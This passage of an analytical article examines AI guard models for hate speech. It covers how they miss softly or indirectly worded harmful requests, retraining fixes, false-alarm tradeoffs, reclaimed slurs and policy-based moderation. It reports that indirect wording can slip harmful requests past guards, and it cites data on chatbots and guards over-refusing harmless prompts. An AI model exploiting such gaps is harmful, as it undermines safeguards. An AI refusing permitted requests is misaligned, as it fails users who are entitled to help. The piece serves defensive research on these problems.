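Karne concludes that a style of wording becomes a shortcut if it appears under only one label. Developers should therefore include each style in both harmful and harmless examples. For instance, a guard trained on softly worded requests to keep Orvans out of a building should also be trained on softly worded questions about renting a flat to an Orvan family.

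*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a company's report on its own guard, describes the same problem in an early version, which was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. It learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather with near certainty. The developers fixed this by translating both kinds. They also paired each narrow type of harmful request with a harmless one that shared its topic and much of its vocabulary. The finished guard did well on public tests, but it combines so many methods that its scores don't show how much the pairing contributed.

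Feng and colleagues studied refusal phrases, another style that appeared almost entirely under one label. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), two chatbots trained only on harmful prompts refused more than 78% of similarly framed harmless ones. Adding such harmless prompts to the training data reduced the refusal rate to between 30% and 66%, but made the chatbots slightly less safe.

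### Alarming words in harmless requests

After retraining on varied wordings of both harmful and harmless requests, the guard still flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. The original guard had flagged only 0.4%. Retraining on the requests as first written had produced even more of these false alarms, so the varied wording didn't cause them. In the training data, such words appeared in the harmful examples but hardly ever in the harmless ones.

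For the last row of the table, Karne therefore added 450 harmless requests that contain alarming words, each in three wordings, along with a penalty for changing the guard's verdict on harmless text. For a harmless example, the loss became:

loss = −log P(safe) + Σ *s* log(*s* / *t*)

Here *s* is the probability the retrained guard gives a label, *t* is the probability the original guard gave it, and the sum runs over the labels. Suppose the original guard rated a harmless request 98% safe and 2% unsafe, and the retrained guard rates it 80% safe and 20% unsafe. The first term is about 0.22, and the penalty adds about 0.30, so training pushes the guard back toward its original rating harder than the first term alone would.

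The false alarm rate on harmless prompts with alarming words fell to 6.8% with the added requests alone and to 4.8% with the penalty as well. But XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so the whole improvement is about 12 prompts. Recall on persuasive prompts dropped from 36% to 23%.

When the only harmless requests in training were ones with alarming words, the guard gave very high harm scores to between 7% and 11% of ordinary prompts. Its threshold then had to rise so far that it caught just 40% of the indirect requests. Increasing the number of alarming-word requests from 450 to 1,500 did not help either.

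Lowering the original guard's threshold would not catch as many indirect requests as retraining does. Even when the original guard flagged 10% of ordinary harmless prompts, it caught only 68% of indirect requests. The guard trained on both sides caught 89% while flagging 1% of harmless prompts.

Retraining had less of an advantage on the other test sets. The original guard caught 53% of those prompts at a false-positive rate of 2%, close to the retrained guard's 55% at 1%, and it flagged only 1.6% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. Also, 21 of the 24 test sets are variations of one benchmark, so they provide less independent evidence than 24 separate benchmarks would.

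### Why Llama Guard 3 tolerates swearing but misses indirect requests

Llama Guard 3 was the most robust model in the English profanity tests by Ye and colleagues, but of the four guards Karne tested, it was the weakest on indirect requests. These results are compatible because the tests check for different shortcuts. A guard can learn that an offensive word alone doesn't make a text harmful without learning that a request can be harmful even if it doesn't state its aim.

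Training data could easily produce this combination. If swearwords appear in both harmful and harmless examples, a guard learns not to rely on them. If nearly all the harmful examples are blunt, it also learns to associate harm with blunt wording. This is an inference, since Meta hasn't published the training data for Llama Guard 3, but the guard's other results fit it. It flagged only 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts that contain alarming words, so it also lets through harmless prompts whose alarming words aren't profanity.

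A tendency to flag few prompts of any kind can't fully explain why Llama Guard 3 does well on harmless swearing and badly on indirect harm. When Karne lowered its threshold until it flagged 10% of ordinary harmless prompts, it still let through 272 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly.

Karne also retrained Llama Guard 3 on the same examples as Qwen3Guard:

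| Training examples | Recall, indirect requests | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original guard) | 5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 41% | 0.1% | 37.3% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 99% | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 91% | 1.3% | 29.6% |
| The same, with matched negatives and a penalty | 90% | 0.8% | 13.3% |

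Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern as Qwen3Guard, but with larger side effects. Training it on harmful and harmless requests in three wordings almost eliminated its weakness on indirect requests, but made it much worse at accepting harmless requests that contain alarming words. The two abilities can change independently, so a developer who improves one needs to test the other.

### Training for the same score on every paraphrase

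Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tried to make guards less sensitive to wording without using any labels. They worked with chatbot answers to ToxiGen prompts instead of with requests. A small language model paraphrased each answer and discarded paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. Training then pushed a guard to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score:

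loss = (1/*n*) × Σ | *p*ᵢ − *p̂* |

Here *p*ᵢ is the guard's probability that paraphrase *i* is safe, *n* is the number of paraphrases, and *p̂* is a shared target calculated from the guard's own scores.

Guards trained to score every version of an answer near the versions' mean safety score became more consistent but slightly less accurate, partly because the training pushed them to call everything safe. Suppose a guard gives four versions of a hostile answer safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.95. The mean is about 0.43, so training towards it would raise the three scores that were about right. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose a target based on how the scores are distributed. When a few are unusually high, as here, they use the 25th percentile, about 0.24.

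With the adjusted target, all six guards in the study changed their verdicts less often. For the larger version of Llama Guard 3, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict 24.7% of the time on average, down from 44.5%. Its accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled answers rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

The 44.5% is the unweighted average of three rates, not a share of all answers. The rates are for answers that the guard first scored as clearly unsafe (50%), uncertain (83%) and clearly safe (0.25%). Verdicts on clearly safe answers hardly ever changed, but verdicts on clearly unsafe answers often did, and those changes are more worrying for catching softened hate.

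The training carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. After training, Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict less often on clearly unsafe answers in these styles (37%, down from 58%) but more often on clearly safe ones (10%, up from 6.5%).

This supports the idea that training can make a guard depend less on wording. But unlike Karne's method, this one takes its target from the guard's existing scores, so a guard that rates every version of a stereotype as safe will learn to do so more consistently. The paraphrases also varied in general style rather than specifically in explicitness.

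That difference may matter, because ordinary rewording sometimes has little effect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guards that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email, in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They reworded the user's instruction in six ways, including making it more polite and more casual. When general-purpose models acted as guards, each rewording changed verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than altering only the spaces did.

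Polite wording alone may therefore not be enough to get a harmful request past a guard if the aim stays clear. But these guards also received the proposed action, which stayed the same however the instruction was worded. A guard that checks a request for a hateful leaflet receives only the request.

### What remains untested for hate

Karne doesn't break down the retraining results by type of harm, so there is no figure for hate alone. Hate and harassment made up about a fifth of the requests, so recall on them could be much lower than the overall 89%, or higher.

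All the requests were single messages in English. The retraining involved two guards, and Karne chose the test requests based on one chatbot's answers. Human annotators confirmed that the indirect versions were usually the least explicit, but they often disagreed with the intended order of the plain and blunt versions. The comparison between indirect requests and the rest is therefore more reliable than the comparison between plain and blunt ones.

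Some hateful content may not fit the method. Karne dropped 67 of the 714 requests originally selected, mostly because a usable set of three versions couldn't be made, and notes that making one is impossible when the harm lies in the claim itself rather than its wording. For example, a demand to exclude Orvans can be blunt or indirect, but the claim that Orvans are worth less than other people is explicit however it is stated.

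The closest evidence on hate speech comes from a related method in which rewording a text changes its label instead of keeping it. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) describes training on pairs of texts in which a small edit turns, for example, a hateful sentence into a harmless one. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) tested sexism and hate speech classifiers on difficult examples and found that those trained on such pairs had higher false-positive rates than those trained without them, possibly because the names of groups are themselves closely associated with hate in the data. Making the wording blunter or softer wouldn't remove that association, so a developer would also need harmless text about the same groups, as in ToxiGen.

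## What stricter detection does to reclaimed slurs and harmless speech

The reliance on words that lets softened hate through also blocks harmless text, and making a guard stricter usually blocks more of it.

### Four harmless messages with the same insult

Suppose a guard has learned to flag any message that contains both "Orvans" and "spongers". It would flag all of these:

- An Orvan comedian calls her show "Spongers and Proud: A Night Out for Orvans".
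- A tenant complains, "The agent told me that Orvans are spongers."
- A neighbour objects, "Orvans aren't spongers, and you should apologise."
- A pupil asks, "Why do people call Orvans spongers?"

The comedian has reclaimed the insult, the tenant is quoting it, and the pupil is asking about it. The neighbour's reply is counter-speech, which challenges hate. A careful reader can tell from the wording that the last three messages aren't attacks. The comedian's title is harder to judge, because a reader who didn't know she was an Orvan might take it as mockery.

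A reclaimed slur sounds hostile to outsiders but friendly to people who know the speaker, whereas a coded term sounds innocent to outsiders and hostile to insiders. In both cases, the text alone may not be enough to determine the meaning.

Stricter detection can also flag a chatbot's harmless answers. The chatbot has to repeat the insult to explain to the pupil where it came from. OpenAI warns developers that its moderation service can flag a refusal or other careful answer that discusses harmful content, and advises them not to block answers automatically based on the scores.

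Developers can try to weaken the link between particular words and hate. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes training examples built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was an object such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 of these examples to an earlier version of the model raised its average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. But every example that names a group is labeled hateful, so a model would have to learn from other data that people also mention groups in harmless sentences.

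### The price of each extra catch

When hate is rare, even a small rise in the false-positive rate can add more false positives than a large improvement in recall adds correct detections. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

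Suppose a guard checks a million messages with the same share of hate, so 2,900 are hateful. The operator lowers the threshold, which raises recall from 60% to 80% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%.

| Illustrative numbers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful messages flagged | 1,740 | 2,320 | +580 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,971 | 19,942 | +9,971 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14.9% | 10.4% | |

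For each extra hateful message it catches, the guard flags about 17 more harmless ones. If *b* is the share of messages that are hateful, the general formula is:

extra false alarms per extra catch = [ rise in false-positive rate × (1 − *b*) ] / [ rise in recall × *b* ]

On a test set that was half hateful, the same change would add only one false alarm for every 20 extra catches. A developer who looked only at that test set would think the lower threshold was an obvious improvement.

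Whether 17 false alarms are too many depends on what the operator does with flagged messages. An operator who blocks them all should accept that many false alarms only if missing a hateful message does at least 17 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. If flagged messages go to a second check instead, a false alarm does much less harm. Hateful messages may also make up a different share of chatbot requests than of tweets.

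Tonneau and colleagues found that real detectors also had no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall on the labelled tweets. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifiers scored as most hateful, 38% were offensive but didn't target a protected group. Other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate without endorsing it.

The classifiers were better at ranking tweets than at labeling them as hateful or not. About half the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. Since 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, a person reading that top group would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample.

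### Three hundred posts containing slurs

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for an anti-Black slur, a homophobic slur and a sexist slur. At least five members of the targeted community had labelled each post. By majority vote, they judged the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts and derogatory in the rest.

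The researchers tested Perspective API, four general chat models and four systems built for moderation: WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and ShieldGemma, a Google guard model. They measured agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the system and the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose annotators label 59 of 100 posts as reclaimed, a model labels 50 as reclaimed, and they agree on 60 posts. Chance agreement is 0.59 × 0.50 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

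Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. The systems did best on the sexist slur and worst on the anti-Black one, for which nearly every kappa was negative. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one. Llama Guard 3 also often flagged reclaimed uses of the anti-Black and homophobic slurs, nearly always giving hate as the reason.

WildGuard's result is striking because it had wrongly flagged only about 1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The slur is the obvious explanation, but the format may also have mattered. Developers built WildGuard to check conversations with chatbots, and its harmless training prompts tended to be questions. Chance and Chang acknowledge that their audit instead had it judge standalone posts as if they were requests. Every post contained a slur, so the audit doesn't show how often WildGuard would flag an ordinary post without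 one.

The annotators also had context that the systems lacked, because they were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the targeted group. Neither the guards nor the chat models, in their basic instructions, were told to assume this. Flagging an anti-Black slur from an unknown writer isn't clearly a mistake, even if the same words would be friendly from a Black writer.

The annotators often disagreed with one another, too. The labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, for which Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement, was 0.21 for the sexist slur, 0.15 for the homophobic slur and 0.06 for the anti-Black slur. Interviews with seven annotators suggested that personal history explained some of the disagreement.

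The moderation systems' results followed the same order from best to worst. Chance and Chang argue that the poor results for the anti-Black slur mainly burden Black users, which may well be right. But some of the difference could come from the labels, since no system can agree closely with a majority vote that might have changed with different annotators. Inconsistent labels would pull kappa toward zero rather than below it, but with only 100 posts per slur, slightly negative values could be random variation.

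The models, which include GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, are also old by now, so the results are weak evidence of how current chatbots would do.

### What OpenAI's moderation service returns

The audit's results on how OpenAI's moderation service responds to new instructions are unsafe to use. Chance and Chang describe the service as writing labels and explanations in free text, but according to OpenAI, the moderation model returns only flags and scores. A developer can request a chatbot's answer and moderation scores together, in which case a separate chat model writes the text. The labels and explanations in the audit therefore probably came from a chat model.

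The service's numerical scores don't have this problem. Many reclaimed posts received high scores for hate or harassment, while many derogatory uses of the sexist slur in the same set of posts scored near zero for hate. No single threshold would have fixed both kinds of mistake.

### Moderation by written policy

Some guards read a written policy each time they check a text, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the guard. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model designed to work this way, with operators supplying their own categories, definitions and thresholds. A community forum for Orvans could permit reclaimed uses of "spongers" while a housing website forbade them.

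ShieldGemma also takes a policy as input, and its standard policy lists racial slurs as an example of forbidden content. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the audit.

Most of that improvement came from flagging fewer posts of every kind. The added statement lowered the probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the anti-Black slur, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the sexist slur, the score fell more for derogatory uses (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). Because most of the posts were reclaimed uses, lowering every score would improve the results. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have given an F1 of about 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's with the new rule.

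Of the chat models given definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3.1 and a small model called WildLlama got worse. The new instructions also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, which may explain some of the improvement. The models' explanations repeated words from the definitions whichever label they chose, so a fluent reference to the policy isn't good evidence that a model applied it.

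Chance and Chang count Llama Guard 3 among the systems with a fixed policy, which they conclude can't be corrected in this way. But they ran it only once, and Inan and colleagues had already shown that the original Llama Guard could follow new category definitions in its prompt.

### Rules for exceptions and rules for implied hate

Detailed rules can work better than a general statement. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) first had three models use a short policy to sort posts from HateXplain, a Twitter and Gab dataset, into hate speech, offensive speech and normal speech. Among posts that mentioned protected groups but weren't hate speech, the models labelled between 41% and 55% as hate speech. Some of those posts were insulting, so not all of the mistakes involved harmless text.

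The researchers then had a stronger model write about ten extra rules:

1. The stronger model studied 480 labelled posts, including those that the short policy had led the guard to misclassify.
2. It wrote exceptions, which the guard checks first, and rules for violations, which the guard checks only if no exception applies. Each rule also states when not to use it.
3. The guard named the rule behind each verdict. This let the researchers count how many mistakes each rule fixed and how many it caused, and then keep, revise or drop it.

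An exception for the tenant's complaint might allow a post that quotes an insult in order to report it, unless the writer agrees with the insult.

The next table shows Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's results on HateXplain and on Social Bias Frames, a collection that also covers implied stereotypes. The F1 scores measure how well the model detects hate in HateXplain and group-targeted offensive posts in Social Bias Frames.

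| | HateXplain, policy only | HateXplain, with rules | Social Bias Frames, policy only | Social Bias Frames, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 68.6% | 73.1% | 80.0% |
| F1 | 72.0 | 77.4 | 78.6 | 83.9 |
| Non-hateful posts about protected groups labelled hate | 56 of 137 | 23 of 137 | 2 of 27 | 5 of 27 |

On HateXplain, the rules prevented more than half of these false alarms, and the F1 score for hate still rose. The rules eliminated false alarms for non-hateful posts about gay people, women and refugees, but seven of the 11 such posts about Jews were still labelled hate, down from nine.

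On Social Bias Frames, the model had the opposite problem. With the short policy, it missed implied hate about nine times as often as it raised a false alarm, so the new rules concentrated on coded and implied stereotypes. They improved detection, but the false-positive rate for posts about protected groups rose from 7.4% to 18.5%. That is a difference of only three posts, so it's weak evidence of how large the effect is, but one would expect an increase when a model is told to look harder for hidden meanings.

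Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that any attempt to reduce missed harm must make a system less useful, slower or more likely to block harmless text. Their employer sells one of the guards they tested. Adjusting a single guard's threshold to catch more harm also raises false alarms. But the HateXplain result shows that better rules can reduce false alarms without making hate detection worse overall. Some of that gain may come from learning how one dataset's annotators used their labels, since the 480 training posts and the test posts came from the same collection.

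### Whether models follow the policy

Even a well-written rule won't help if the model doesn't follow it. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small models which of 500 posts to remove, first without a policy and then with one that limited removal to explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics. Under the policy, Llama 3.1 8B reversed 51% of its earlier removals, and Mistral 7B reversed 73%.

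The other removals didn't necessarily break the new rule. Llama had removed 373 of the 500 posts, but only 350 had labels other than hate speech, so at least 23 of the posts it removed were labelled hate speech. The new rule may have still required removing some of those. Further training on examples of the new policy raised Llama's reversal rate to 61% but lowered Mistral's to 64%, so training isn't a dependable fix either.

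Few results on hate speech are available for newer policy-reading models. *CoPE* (2025) reports that a small model of this kind had an F1 of 91% for hate speech on its developers' own test set, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. The two tied at 84% on Ethos, a public test set. GPT-4o had 97% precision and 78% recall on the developers' set, so its hate labels were usually correct but it missed 22% of the hate speech. These scores don't show how either model handles softened hate or reclaimed slurs.

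Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that gpt-oss-safeguard had 46.3% accuracy on an internal OpenAI test that applies several policies at once, slightly above GPT-5's 43.2%. That test isn't specific to hate. Karne's hate and harassment requests are a closer match, and gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest difference between those the chatbot refused and those it answered.

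### Missed hate and silenced speech

People who worry most about missed hate argue that a safeguard that catches only explicit wording leaves users exposed to hate that is phrased more carefully. They can also point to how much hate stays online. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of hateful tweets were still up five months later, including some that called for mass violence. Scams were much more likely to disappear. The researchers estimate that a typical user would see about one hateful tweet every two days, and they cite studies linking such exposure to worse mental health and to violence.

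Stricter safeguards could silence people who have done nothing wrong. Chance and colleagues cite research showing that automated moderation disproportionately removes posts by Black, trans and gender-queer users. Much of the harmless speech at risk comes from the targets of hate. For example, a chatbot protects the agent if it refuses to help the Orvan tenant write a complaint because the complaint quotes the agent.

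Supporters of both positions can therefore claim to defend the same people. They disagree mainly about which mistake does more harm, and the answer may depend on the setting. Blocking a request for a leaflet could keep thousands of people from reading it, but a chatbot that refuses to explain an insult to someone who asks privately protects almost nobody.

Tonneau and colleagues think platforms could reduce both kinds of mistake by having AI rank posts and people make the decisions. They estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hateful English tweets would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. Chance and Chang also recommend human review when the meaning depends on who is speaking. Neither proposal transfers easily to chatbots, because users expect an answer within seconds. But a chatbot, unlike a filter, can ask what the user means.

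### When readers dispute the code

Stricter detection could also flag people who use a term without its coded meaning. A guard that treated every term on DogBench's list as coded could flag an argument for lower taxes as racist. The writer would have trouble proving that they meant nothing more, because someone using the term as code would also deny it.

The reply is that people use codes because they can deny the meaning. A safeguard that required openly stated hostility would catch only explicit hate, and anyone could avoid it by learning a few substitute words. Some codes, such as the stock phrase about Jewish surnames that Grok repeated, also have a well-documented history.

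Neither argument settles a particular case. A term's history shows that some people have used it as a code, but not that this writer is doing so. When GPT-4 assessed passages containing known coded terms, it confidently identified only about one in six matches as coded uses. For an invented spelling with no ordinary use, the history may be enough. For a phrase such as "Tuesday guests", a fair judgement needs other evidence in the message, such as a demand to keep the guests out of the building.

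Asking more people doesn't always produce a clear answer either. Crowd workers often disagreed about posts in the Implicit Hate Corpus, and members of a targeted group showed low agreement about posts containing reclaimed slurs. Those slurs were well known, so this second disagreement is only indirect evidence about coded terms, but it weakens the assumption that consulting the targeted group would reveal a single correct meaning.

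Someone still has to decide which meanings go into the policy, and people who distrust that person will distrust the blocks. A written rule at least gives them something specific to challenge. In the HateXplain test, the guard cited a rule for 99.6% of its verdicts, so an operator could tell a user which rule the guard cited for a block. Badhe and Tiwari caution that these citations are the model's explanation of its decision and don't prove that the rule caused it.
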